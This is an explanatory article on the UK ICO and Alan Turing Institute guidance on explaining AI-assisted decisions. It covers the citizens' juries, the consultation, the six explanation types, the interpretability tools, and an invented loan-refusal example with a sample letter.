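# "Explaining decisions made with AI": the guidance of the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute

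## Why the guidance was commissioned and what the public was asked, 2017 to 2020

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) is guidance for organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. It covers what an organisation should tell the people those decisions are about. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the national institute for data science and AI. The first of its three parts is for data protection officers and compliance teams, the second for technical staff and the third for senior managers. The guidance is voluntary good practice, not a statutory code, which is a code of practice that the law requires and that courts and the regulator must take into account. The ICO and the Turing did not intend it as a complete guide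 to complying with data protection law.

A bank might refuse someone a loan because a model trained on past borrowers predicts that they will default. If the applicant asks why, the member of staff who answers can see the score but not what produced it, and the people who built the model may not be able to explain it much better. Without a reason, the applicant cannot tell whether the bank relied on a wrong figure, or what to change before trying again.

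The predicted default is an AI output. Outputs are mostly predictions like this one, recommendations (a news article someone might like) or classifications (this email is spam). A decision about a person is AI-assisted if it uses such an output, whether or not a human takes part. If no human takes a meaningful part, the decision is solely automated. A black-box model is one that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot readily follow. The Royal Society notes in a policy briefing on AI and interpretability that some of these models are too complicated for even expert users to understand.

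Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, including a model's predictions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore covers the loan model but not a weather forecasting model. This EU law took effect in the UK in 2018, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Among other things, the GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of certain solely automated decisions.

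### The commission

The guidance came out of industrial policy. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review of how to grow the UK's AI industry. One of their recommendations for increasing the uptake of AI was that the ICO and the Turing should "develop a framework for explaining processes, services and decisions delivered by AI". In its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, the government narrowed this to guidance on explaining AI decisions. The two bodies called the work Project ExplAIn.

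The ICO and the Turing Institute found little existing research on what people want from explanations of AI decisions, so they did their own and published the results in June 2019 as the *Project explAIn Interim report*. On the ICO's behalf, Hubbard (2019) announced in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* a public consultation that summer and a final text in the autumn. But the draft, also called *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), did not come out until December, and the final version followed in May 2020.

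### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a panel of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses over several days, deliberate, and answer a question of public policy. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute preferred it to a survey or focus groups because the subject was too complex for quick opinions. The ICO commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which was studying public attitudes to AI in healthcare. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that devised the method, ran the juries with a British social enterprise, Citizens' Juries c.i.c. One jury sat in Coventry from 18 to 22 February 2019, and the other sat in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March.

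The fullest account is in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and had 451 applicants for 36 places, 18 in each city. They chose jurors to match the population of England on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and screened out anyone with expert knowledge or a conflicting interest. They also matched jurors' prior attitudes towards leaving more decisions entirely to machines with the results of a national survey of 2,074 adults. Twenty-three of the 36 were initially uncomfortable with the idea. Each juror received £500 for the five days, plus expenses.

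On the first two days the jurors heard from a statistician on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, a lawyer on data protection, and two academics who argued for opposite sides. They then worked through four scenarios. In the first, an NHS system diagnoses stroke from scans, symptoms and medical history. In the others, the NHS uses AI to rank patients waiting for a kidney by their risk of rejecting it, a private company uses AI to choose which job applicants to interview, and a police force uses AI to select low-level offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

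For each scenario the jurors chose between the same three systems, which van der Veer and colleagues describe as follows:

- System A is an expert system, a set of "if–then" rules that human specialists wrote. It is right 75% of the time, which is worse than a human expert, and can explain its decisions in full.
- System B is a random forest, an older kind of machine learning. It matches a human expert at 85%, and can show which features of a case mattered but not how they mattered.
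- System C is a deep neural network. It is right 95% of the time and offers no explanation.

The votes of the 36 jurors were:

| Scenario | System A (75%, full explanation) | System B (85%, partial) | System C (95%, none) | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
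| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The medical results are one-sided enough to be credible despite the small sample of 36 jurors. The recruitment result is weaker than it looks, because system B led only in Coventry, where 14 of the 18 jurors chose it. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems. In the other scenarios, the two juries voted similarly.

In the medical cases, the jurors reasoned mostly from consequences. An accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives, and accurate matching wastes fewer kidneys. One juror compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also observed that doctors do not usually explain how they reached a stroke diagnosis, so patients would lose little if an AI system gave no explanation either. They still worried that doctors might rely on the system and lose their skills, and that nobody could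 tell them who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

Jurors saw recruitment differently because they doubted that there is one best person for a job. They therefore considered accuracy a less meaningful goal and valued feedback that a rejected applicant could use more highly. The criminal justice scenario produced the most heated discussion. Jurors wanted explanations so that offenders would know what to work on and the police could show that there was no bias. Some doubted that a machine could judge at all how likely a person was to reoffend. A few argued that human decisions are often prejudiced and that an AI system might correct them.

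On the last day, the jurors discussed general questions. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, no juror concluded that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted explanations where a human decision-maker would not normally give any. Where humans usually explain their decisions, most jurors wanted a similar explanation from AI. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, the Manchester researchers' page on the project, also records the view that the need for an explanation depends on context.

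### How much the votes can show

The choice between accuracy and explanation was artificial, and the organisers picked the accuracy figures to give clear and consistent options, not to reflect how real systems perform. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concede that some experts, including some of the industry participants they later consulted, consider the trade-off a false dichotomy, since there are ways to explain highly accurate systems too. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that a simple model does about as well as a complex one on some medical problems.

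The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge a second limitation, which matters more for the medical votes. The design arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about robustness, meaning how well a system holds up when conditions change or something goes wrong. Jurors may therefore have trusted the 95% figure too much and given explanations too little thought. The wording of the questions may also have led them to think as members of the majority for whom the system is right. van der Veer and colleagues list a difference in witnesses among their limitations. Witnesses for the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, but in the other two scenarios jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts and from nobody subject to such decisions.

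Even taken at face value, the jurors' preference for accuracy does not settle whether people are owed an explanation. The jurors were choosing a system in advance, and system C is an easy choice for stroke because it gets five patients in a hundred wrong, compared with twenty-five for system A. The jurors did not vote on what those five patients could ask for afterwards. One juror came close to this question by remarking that explanations of kidney decisions matter only when a case goes wrong and leads to an enquiry. Thirteen jurors thought an explanation at least fairly important in the kidney scenario, but at least ten of them must have given it up for accuracy by voting for system C, since only three jurors chose anything else.

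The exercise also used "explanation" narrowly, to mean how far someone could trace the system's reasoning. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute themselves inferred that a patient with no interest in that might still want to know how the hospital tested the system, or whom to contact about a mistake.

van der Veer and colleagues, whose co-authors include two ICO staff, take the votes further. They argue that a categorical legal rule entitling everyone to an explanation, whatever the circumstances, may go against both people's preferences and their interests, and that policy should vary by domain. The jury results do support varying the policy. They are much thinner support for denying an explanation to someone who asks for one, because nobody asked the jurors about that.

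### What industry said

In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing held three roundtables, one for data scientists and researchers, one for senior executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from the private sector, nine from the public sector and five from charities and similar bodies. Few represented small firms.

The executives thought the jurors' demands were modest and achievable. Some went further and told the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that organisations use technical difficulty as an excuse when the obstacle is more likely to be cost. Participants also warned that explaining too much could alarm people, give away trade secrets, expose other people's personal data, or help someone game the system. Within firms, it was often unclear who was responsible for explaining decisions, particularly where the firm had bought its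 system ready-made, and some products reached the market before the compliance team had seen them. Some participants found it unclear whether the law gave them any reason to explain decisions at all, and participants asked for guidance that separated legal requirements from good practice.

They disagreed about whether explanations of AI decisions should meet a higher standard than explanations of human ones. Some sided with the jurors and saw no reason for a higher standard. Others replied that human practice is a poor benchmark because people often give self-serving explanations that misdescribe how they decided.

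### From context to guidance

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute saw that organisations would find a case-by-case approach hard to operate, so they offered a list of explanation types to choose from. The final guidance has six: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Five contextual factors help an organisation decide which to put first: the sector, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency of the decision and the audience.

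The guidance's advice resembles the jurors' reasoning. For urgent decisions, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggest first explaining what the outcome means for the person and how the organisation has tested the system, which is roughly what jurors cared about in the stroke scenario. Where a decision rests on social data, such as someone's behaviour or demographic characteristics, they suggest explaining what data was used and what the organisation did about bias. Context therefore mostly determines which explanation comes first. Even for something as minor as product recommendations, they advise explaining the basic reasons and who is responsible.

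The six explanation types are the ICO's and the Turing's interpretation of what the jurors cared about, and no juror voted on them. The jurors never considered the content, format or timing of an explanation, and the interim report left for further work the question of which explanation types matched the jurors' purposes. The ICO (2020) later made the link sound closer than it was, stating in its reply to consultation comments that the types "were based on responses received during the Citizens' Jury exercises".

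### The consultation

The consultation on the draft ran until 24 January 2020 and drew 42 responses by survey and 26 by email. The private sector was the largest group, with 33 responses. Respondents could skip questions, so the totals vary. By the ICO's count, 30 of 39 found the explanation types clear and 34 of 39 found the guidance's four principles helpful. The section on tools for extracting the reasons behind a model's output was clear or very clear to 23 of 33. These results come from a small, self-selected group and measure whether the draft made sense to organisations, not whether other people would understand the explanations it describes.

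Other answers were less favourable. Sixteen of 33 respondents thought steps were missing from the draft's step-by-step method, and half of those who answered did not feel confident about training staff to interpret a system's outputs. Several mistook the draft for a statement of legal requirements, a confusion that roundtable participants had warned about, and many believed they would have to give every person all the information listed. Others found the second part too long and technical, or complained that the draft assumed firms build their own systems when many buy them.

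The ICO accepted most of this. It reworded passages that had sounded like legal requirements and made clear that organisations should consider the listed information but need not supply all of it. It added advice for firms that buy systems, expanded the advice on training staff, and moved some technical material into annexes. It renamed the "steps" as "tasks" to show that their order was not fixed. It kept the six types of explanation, but the first part now divided each between how the organisation had built and run the system and what had happened in a particular case.

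The ICO turned down other requests. Some respondents had objected that nothing in the draft was written from the point of view of the person receiving the decision. The ICO replied that the guidance was for organisations and that the juries had represented the public. Others asked for a discussion of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which the juries had spent five days considering. The ICO decided this was outside the guidance's scope and left it to a separate framework for auditing AI systems, which was then in preparation.

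## The six types of explanation published in May 2020

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute divide each type of explanation into a process-based explanation, which covers how the organisation designed, governed and deployed its system, and an outcome-based explanation, which covers one decision. If a screening tool rejects a woman's job application, the process-based explanation might cover how the employer checked the tool for bias, while the outcome-based explanation might cover which parts of her CV counted against her.

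The two bodies want both because they think the main aim of explaining a decision is to justify it to the person it affects. Clear reasons do little to justify a decision if the system was badly built, and a well-governed system can still make a mistake about one applicant. The Alan Turing Institute's course page *Transparency and Explainability* derives the two halves from two dictionary senses of "transparent". The first is that people can see through something, which for AI means knowing how and why a model behaved as it did. The second is that something is open to inspection and free from secrets, which for AI means that the organisation can justify both the result and the way it built the system.

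If a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, the outcome-based part of the explanation should also cover how and why that person reached their judgement with the help of the AI output.

| Type | Question | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why this decision? | How the organisation chose a suitably interpretable model and set up its procedures for explaining results | Which inputs mattered, in plain language, and how the statistical result applies to this person |
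| Responsibility | Who is behind the system, and who can review the decision? | Roles at each stage, including outside suppliers, and who is ultimately accountable | Strictly none, but the organisation should say how to get a human review |
| Data | What data went into it? | Source, collection and quality of the training and test data | The data used about this person, its source and sometimes the meaning of the output |
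| Fairness | Is the system unbiased, and did it treat me equitably? | Measures against bias and the results of fairness tests | How similar people fared |
| Safety and performance | How well does the system work? | How the organisation measures and monitors accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Assurance that the system ran properly this time, with its test results and their uncertainty |
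| Impact | What does this mean for me and for society? | How the organisation assessed the effects and will monitor them | What each possible result means for this person, and what might have changed it |

### What goes into each type

People can use a rationale explanation to challenge a decision if the reasoning looks flawed, or to work out what to do differently next time if it looks sound. The organisation needs to know which features of the data, and which interactions between them, mattered most, and to explain this in everyday language. It should also show how a statistical result takes account of the person's own circumstances, which is difficult because the model learned its patterns from other people. Under outcome, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute list the system's "formal and logical rationale", meaning how the organisation verified the system against its specification. This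 seems misplaced, because the verification would be the same for every applicant.

The two bodies acknowledge that the responsibility explanation is, strictly speaking, only about process, but they still expect the organisation to tell people how to request a human review or object to the use of AI, whom to contact, how long the review will take, what the reviewer will consider and how they will present their own decision. A team or job title is enough as a contact. One of the people involved in the review should have implemented the original decision. That person can explain how they used the system's output, but involving them makes the review less independent. The other types of explanation are of limited use without this one, because an applicant who discovers that the tool misread her CV needs someone to report the error to.

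A data explanation lets a person spot inputs that are wrong, irrelevant or missing. Information about the training data is mainly there to reassure people. The organisation should be able to show who chose that data, how it vetted any data it bought, and how it divided the data between training, validation and testing. Sometimes the output needs explaining too. For example, a fraud detection system might give each customer a distance measure, which is a number for how far their transaction history lies from other people's. A customer could check that every transaction is correct and still not know what the number means.

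Fairness explanations are meant to build trust, but they can also give someone grounds for a challenge if the explanation suggests unfair treatment. The guidance divides fairness into four kinds:

- Dataset fairness concerns whether the training and test data are representative, relevant, accurate and up to date.
- Design fairness concerns what the developers chose to predict and from which inputs. They should look for hidden proxies, which are innocuous-looking inputs that stand in for something like race or sex.
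- Outcome fairness concerns whether the system has discriminatory effects. The organisation should state which formal definition of fairness it adopted and why, because definitions differ in how they share out benefits or errors between groups.
- Implementation fairness concerns the staff who use the system. Their training should cover automation bias (relying on outputs too much) and automation-distrust bias (relying on them too little).

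The outcome-based half of a fairness explanation covers how the system treated people similar to the recipient. It differs from outcome fairness, and The Alan Turing Institute's course page avoids the confusion by calling the latter metric-based fairness. For the explanation, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute suggest checking whether someone with similar characteristics but a different gender or ethnicity would have received the same decision. A crude version of this check can miss proxies. In the guidance's recruitment example, a model learns from data in which attending an all-male school is associated with getting a senior job. Changing the gender on an application but not the school might leave the score unchanged, even though the model puts women at a disadvantage.

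The safety and performance explanation covers a system's accuracy (the proportion of outputs that are correct), reliability (how dependably it does what its designers intended), security (protection against tampering and leaks) and robustness, which here includes resistance to deliberate attacks. The explanation can reassure people, help the technically minded judge whether the system suits its purpose, or give someone grounds to contest a result. An organisation can also use it to justify choosing this system over another system or a human. It cannot guarantee that the output was right for a particular person, so the outcome-based half consists largely of overall test results, with error bars and an assurance that nothing malfunctioned.

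The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the current web version of this part of the guidance, contains a slip in one of its examples of measuring accuracy, "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". Precision is true positives divided by all positive outputs, so it concerns false positives. The measure for false negatives is sensitivity, which is true positives divided by all real cases. A cancer tool that flags the ten most obvious tumours out of a hundred, and nothing else, has perfect precision but misses ninety. An organisation that copied the example could tell patients that it had guarded against missed cancers when it had guarded against false alarms.

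Impact explanations are often best given before the decision, so that people can judge whether they want to take part. This assumes they have a choice, which many job applicants do not have. For a particular decision, the organisation might explain the consequences of each possible result and whether different behaviour would have led to a better result. Explaining the effect of different behaviour overlaps heavily with the rationale explanation.

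### Which explanations come first

Four principles underlie the six types. To be transparent, an organisation should tell people in advance that it will use AI in a decision about them, and then give them a truthful and meaningful explanation. To be accountable, it should put someone in charge of explainability, provide a capable human contact, and keep evidence of its design choices and of the explanations it gave. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute link transparency to the rationale and data types, and accountability to the responsibility type. Both principles extend GDPR principles of the same names.

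Considering context means fitting the model, the explanation and the governance to the setting. Reflecting on impacts means asking from the start how the system could affect individuals and society. This principle underlies the fairness, safety and performance, and impact types of explanation, and the guidance extends it to the biosphere and future generations.

The five contextual factors are more practical:

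- Domain, meaning the sector or setting, is "perhaps the most crucial" of the five. Someone who applies for a mortgage, for instance, expects reasons that match established lending standards.
- Impact ranges from the trivial, such as a system that directs airport passengers to a ticket counter, to decisions about life or liberty. Fairness, safety and performance, and impact explanations often matter more as the stakes rise.
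- Data matters partly because people can change some of it. A customer can alter their spending but not their genes, so they have more use for reasons based on spending.
- Urgency affects how much time people have to think about an explanation before they must act.
- Audience concerns what recipients already know. People familiar with the subject can make more of a rationale explanation, while others may prefer to leave the reasoning to an expert such as their doctor. As a general rule, organisations should cater for the most vulnerable recipients.

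In one example, the guidance applies the factors to a recruitment tool that sorts CVs into rejections and invitations to interview. Because the tool relies on social and demographic data in a field with a history of discrimination, the guidance calls for a fairness explanation. It adds that an applicant may want an impact explanation and that a data explanation might help.

In the second example, a system trained on millions of MRI images helps a radiologist identify cancer. It could fail unexpectedly on an unfamiliar pattern, with catastrophic results for the patient. The safety and performance explanation therefore takes the place that the fairness explanation had in the recruitment example. Fairness may still matter, though here because the hospital might need to show that the system is accurate for every demographic group.

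Both examples begin with rationale and responsibility, which the two bodies recommend prioritising in most cases. This is in tension with their advice that patients may prefer to hear first what a diagnosis means for them and how safe the system is. They partly resolve this by explaining that an organisation should document rationale and responsibility first but need not present them first. Elsewhere, however, they suggest that the priority explanations can come first in what the recipient sees. They concede that choosing is "not an exact science", and organisations may drop types that do not apply or draw up their own list.

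### Benefits and risks

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute argue that explaining AI decisions helps organisations comply with the law, win customers' trust and run their systems better. The last benefit is the most certain, because staff have to understand a system before they can explain it, and that understanding helps the organisation however the recipient responds to the explanation. Explanations may also reveal discrimination that would otherwise be hard to spot. An organisation that doesn't explain its decisions risks regulatory action, a bad reputation and a public that is more wary of AI.

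Participants in the industry roundtables had warned of four dangers in explaining too much, and the guidance has an answer to each:

- Detail about a complex system may breed distrust. The two bodies reply that their methods help turn complexity into understandable reasons. Where fairness or physical wellbeing is the central issue, an organisation can reassure people with fairness and safety explanations, without going deeply into the rationale.
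- Competitors might learn trade secrets. The two bodies do not think this will normally happen, since no explanation has to include source code. An organisation that withholds detail, such as the weight of each feature, should record why.
- Rationale, data and fairness explanations could expose other people's personal data, for example through comparisons with similar cases. Organisations should assess this in a data protection impact assessment, the risk review that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.
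- People might game the system. The two bodies accept that an organisation looking for fraud or other misconduct has a stronger need to hold back, particularly on rationale. It should still start by assuming full openness and remove only what it must. In most other settings they see little danger, and a person who adjusts their behaviour to get a better result may be doing what both sides want.

These answers are sensible, but they let the organisation judge its own case. The guidance does not require it to show the recipient its recorded reasons for withholding information. This is most troubling in fraud detection, where an innocent customer with an unusual transaction history badly needs to know what the distance measure means, but the bank has its best excuse for saying little about it.

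### Can governance statements stand in for reasons?

Much research on explainable AI has focused on the inner workings of models. The guidance includes much more than this in an explanation, and there is some evidence that people want the broader information. *Information That Matters* (2024) reports interviews with people who knew little about AI, covering two systems, one for employment prediction and one for health monitoring. Participants asked about each system's data, context and use as well as its specifications. But they were deciding whether to adopt the systems, so their questions are weaker evidence of what someone wants to know after a rejection.

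*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) argues philosophically for widening the definition. It holds that explanations of individual outputs are necessary but not sufficient, because AI systems embody value judgements that affect consequential decisions. For example, a list of the inputs that mattered most in one decision would not reveal which definition of fairness an employer had chosen.

Several philosophers also doubt how much people can learn from a model's logic. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, disputes that the usual technical methods show a model's reasons for its classifications. *Explanation and the right to explanation* argues that what people want from explanations is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and that it would be better to evaluate such systems by their outcomes. On that view, fairness and safety explanations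 are useful even when the rationale is simple enough to explain. O'Hara (2020), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy and practice of explanation*, argues that explaining is a social process and that a computed account of an output can only be part of it. The responsibility type suits this view well because it gives the recipient a person to question.

An organisation could use the wider definition to avoid giving reasons at all, and parts of the guidance make this easy. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute note that for most types of explanation, an organisation can take the information from its governance decisions and documentation. Their answer on distrust lets organisations rely on fairness and safety explanations in the hardest cases. An employer with a black-box model could send a rejected applicant an accurate account of its bias testing that still leaves her unable to tell whether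 the tool misread her CV.

The ICO and the Turing Institute do, however, put rationale among the priorities in most cases, and they warn organisations against giving people just any explanation. They also recommend making every relevant type available, including those the organisation did not prioritise. An employer that sent out only process-based statements would therefore be ignoring much of the guidance. It would still be hard to say exactly where the employer fell short, because the guidance is voluntary, lets organisations choose their own types and mostly lists what they "may need to show". *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) makes the same criticism of the GDPR, arguing that even a strongly enforced duty to explain would be a pyrrhic victory without clear criteria for judging the explanations.

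The audience for a process-based explanation also matters. Gillis and Simons argue that the debate should be about justification rather than a right to explanation, and that a suitable explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. They favour holding whole systems to account over giving technical explanations to isolated individuals. This supports the guidance's interest in governance but suggests a different main audience. An auditor might be able to check whether an employer tested its tool properly, but a job applicant cannot. The guidance names auditors among its audiences, though it is chiefly about the people affected.

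Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, propose a more detailed scheme, which they developed with industry partners in two small pilots on loans and school places. It describes an explanation along nine dimensions, such as its source, timing and intended recipient. Another dimension, the explanation's goal, separates helping people understand a decision, which covers justification, fairness, accountability and performance, from helping them act on it by contesting the output, correcting data or obtaining human intervention. The guidance mixes the two goals, so a single fairness explanation may serve both to build trust and to support a challenge.

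Tsakalakis and colleagues also cite a list of what explanations of solely automated decisions should contain at a minimum: the information taken into account, the rationale, the key decision points, the alternatives considered and why they were not preferred, how to ask for a review, and how to appeal and on what grounds. The employer's account of its bias testing would not supply any of these, because each concerns either the particular decision or what the person can do about it.

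## How an organisation produces an explanation, and how the method has been used since 2020

To tell a rejected applicant which parts of her CV counted against her, an employer needs a system that provides this information and staff who can explain it. Part 2 of the guidance divides the work into six tasks. According to the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, organisations can carry out several at once, repeat them or make their own plan.

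### Choosing explanations and preparing data

In the first task, the organisation chooses which types of explanation to prioritise and records its reasons. It does this before designing or buying anything, an approach that the ICO's *Task 1* calls "explanation-by-design". People need more detail when the stakes are higher. A system that ranks patients in a critical care unit needs far more explaining than one that ranks complaints to a luxury retailer.

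The second task is to collect and prepare data with the explanation in mind. The ICO's *Task 2* advises keeping inputs in a form that people recognise, such as age or location, rather than transforming them into abstract combinations. People who label training data should also note their reasons, for example "this x-ray contains a tumour because…". When the system later flags a new x-ray, staff can look up the notes on the most similar x-rays in the training data. The notes help, but they record why a person saw a tumour in the earlier x-ray, and the model may have flagged the new one for a different reason.

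The ICO also describes PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording which data, people and steps led to a decision. Software can search these records to find, for example, where a figure came from or who approved it. An online demonstrator applies PROV to a loan decision. PROV cannot explain the model itself, so an organisation still has to do the third task.

### When to use an interpretable model

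In the third task, the organisation picks a model and works out how to get reasons from it. The ICO's *Task 3* lists 11 techniques as broadly interpretable, including regression, decision trees and rule lists. A decision tree's explanation is the path to the result, and each branch along it is a reason. Regression is popular in regulated fields because a model can be linear (each unit of change in an input moves the result by the same amount), monotonic (the result always moves in one direction as an input rises) and sparse (it has few inputs). A model's size also matters, because people can't follow a tree with thousands of branches.

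The ICO's list of black boxes includes neural networks, support vector machines, and ensemble methods such as random forests, which combine the results of many models.

The choice of model depends heavily on the data. If the data describes people's behaviour or social characteristics, the organisation should prefer an interpretable model and avoid black boxes because of the risk of discrimination. The same applies to unconventional data used in decisions about people, such as social media posts or readings from a phone's motion sensors. A lender that uses GPS location to judge credit risk should record what the location is supposed to show about the borrower. For biological or physical data, the ICO is more open to complex models in scientific research and in operational tasks such as vehicle navigation. Where safety is at stake, accuracy, reliability, security and robustness should weigh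 heavily in the choice.

An employer that followed this advice would be wary of the random forest that most Coventry jurors chose for recruitment. For the jurors, though, choosing a simpler system would have meant losing a good deal of accuracy. The ICO thinks the loss is often smaller in practice, since interpretable models can perform very well and careful data preparation can improve them further.

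### When a black box is acceptable

For some tasks, such as classifying images or recognising speech, the most effective models are likely to be opaque. The ICO accepts the use of these "black box" models if the organisation has thought through the risks in advance and has the resources to use them responsibly. The organisation must also have supplementary explanation tools, which estimate what drove a model's outputs. These tools must be good enough to reduce the risks and give people meaningful information about the reasons for any result. The organisation should record how it chose the model.

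Read strictly, the requirement for tools rules out the unexplained neural network that most jurors chose for diagnosing strokes. But the ICO asks only for a "domain-appropriate level of explainability", so a hospital could argue that patients need less explanation than loan applicants.

Banks and insurers told the ICO and the Turing that they use an interpretable model for decisions about customers and train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data to compare performance or find useful inputs. The ICO allows this if the firm documents it. If the challenger's results influence actual decisions, for example because staff see them, the firm must hold it to the same standard of explanation as the main model.

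The ICO's *Annexe 3* compares 11 kinds of supplementary tool. Some are global, meaning that they describe a model's behaviour as a whole, and others are local, meaning that they explain a single result. Four of them illustrate the range:

- A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree, that learns to reproduce the black box's predictions. R², a standard measure of fit, shows how closely the two agree. Because the surrogate has to be simple enough to read, it often misses interactions between inputs.
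- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation) makes many altered versions of one case, runs them through the black box and fits a simple linear model to the results. Versions closest to the original count most. There is no settled definition of "close", and a small change in it can produce a very different explanation.
- SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It measures how the prediction changes when a random value replaces one input, and averages this over all combinations of the other inputs. The calculation soon becomes too large to do exactly. It also treats inputs as independent, so it may test the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.
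- A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. It is useful where people can act on it, as with debts. Often many different changes would work, so the choice between them can be arbitrary.

The ICO recommends combining charts of how the model behaves, measures of which inputs matter and how they interact, and counterfactuals for individual cases.

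### From a model's output to a conversation

The fourth task is to judge whether a pattern in the data is a good reason for a decision about a particular person, which none of these tools can do. In an example from the ICO's *Task 4*, a model rejects a job candidate who spent several years caring full-time for family, because long unemployment correlates with poor performance at work. A member of staff has to consider whether that pattern applies to a carer.

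The ICO wants staff to pick out the correlations that they think reasonably explain the outcome. The explanation could mislead if staff remove a correlation from it but leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a gap in employment caused a candidate's rejection and the reviewer considers the gap irrelevant. Leaving it out of the letter would give the candidate a false account, so the reviewer needs to reconsider the decision without counting the gap.

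The fifth task is to train staff for this. The ICO's *Task 5* covers basic statistics, measures of uncertainty, and the tendency to trust a system too much or too little. Staff may defer to a system because they fear blame for overruling it, and over time they may lose the skill to decide without it. The ICO also advises trainers not to portray AI as humanlike. It does not suggest how to check whether the training has worked, such as by tracking how often staff overrule the system and whether they are right to do so.

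The last task is to present the explanation, and the ICO's *Task 6* recommends doing so in layers, with the priority types of explanation first and the rest a click or a page away. People should learn how the system works before the decision and get the reasons for their own result afterwards. Some lenders can also show applicants in advance how different answers would affect the result. The ICO wants the explanation to start a conversation, so people should be able to discuss it with a competent member of staff even if they do not want to contest the decision.

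### Roles, records and bought-in systems

In Part 3 of the guidance, the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* gives a product manager the job of setting the requirements for explanations. Developers build a system that can meet those requirements, and the staff who use the system combine its outputs with other evidence. Compliance teams and senior managers should expect assurances from the product manager that the system is explainable enough. In a small firm, one or two people may fill all these roles.

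An organisation that buys an AI system is still mainly responsible for explaining decisions made with it. If the system is not explainable on its own, the buyer may need another model alongside it to help explain it. The supplier should also train the buyer's staff. The buyer has the most power to negotiate these arrangements before it signs the contract.

The ICO's *Policies and procedures* suggests writing explainability into impact assessments, which organisations should complete before work on a system begins. *Documentation* lists many things to record, from the alternatives considered at the start to the contact details for querying a decision. Organisations need not record all of them, and a system that recommends groceries needs less documentation than one used in recruitment. One of the most useful items is a history of the model's versions, because a person who applies twice may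 get different results from different versions.

### An invented example: refusing a loan

The bank, the applicant and the figures in this example are invented. The bank uses logistic regression, one of the interpretable techniques, to predict whether applicants will default:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.9 × missed payments + 2.5 × debt-to-income ratio − 0.1 × years in job

The bank counts payments missed in the past 12 months. Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default, so a score of zero means a 50% probability of default. The bank refuses a loan if the probability is higher than 50%.

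Ms Ellis has missed two payments, has debts equal to 60% of her yearly income and has been in her job for a year. Her score is −2.0 + 1.8 + 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.2, which is a probability of 77%, so the bank refuses. To find out why her score is high, it compares her with an average applicant:

| Factor | Ms Ellis | Average applicant | Added to her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 |
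| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
| Years in job | 1 | 5 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 |

The three add up to 2.77, the whole difference between her score and the average applicant's −1.57 (17%). For a linear formula like this one, SHAP would give the same three numbers if it used the same average for comparison.

The bank then looks for changes that would have reversed the decision. With no missed payments, her score would be −0.6, or 35%, and she would get the loan. With one missed payment, it would be 0.3, or 57%, and she would still be refused. If only her debts changed, she would have to cut them to 12% of her income to get the loan. If only her time in the job changed, she would need another 12 years. Her payment record is therefore the most useful thing to tell her about.

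A lending officer also checks whether her short time in the job is misleading, and learns that she moved to a better-paid post. If the officer treats her as having the average five years, the risk is still 69%. The letter might read:

> Dear Ms Ellis,
>
> We are sorry that we cannot offer you the loan you applied for.
>
> We use a computer model to estimate the risk that a borrower will not repay. It put your risk at 77%, and we refuse loans above 50%. The main reason is that you missed two payments, in March and June. Your debts, which equal 60% of your yearly income, also counted against you. So did your short time in your job, but we would have refused the loan even if you had been there for five years.
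>
> With no missed payments, your risk would have been 35% and we would have approved the loan. With one, it would have been 57%, which is still too high. We only count the past 12 months, so both payments will have dropped out by next July. We cannot promise you a loan then, because your circumstances or our rules may change.
>
> Please check these figures. Your payment record came from a credit reference agency and the rest from your application. If anything is wrong, tell us and we will look again.
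>
> Sam Reid, a lending officer, made this decision using the model's estimate and your application. You can call our lending review team on the number above to talk it through or ask for a review. A second officer will lead the review, consider anything you send us, and write to you with a decision and reasons within 14 days.
>
> Our website explains how we test the model for accuracy and unfair bias.

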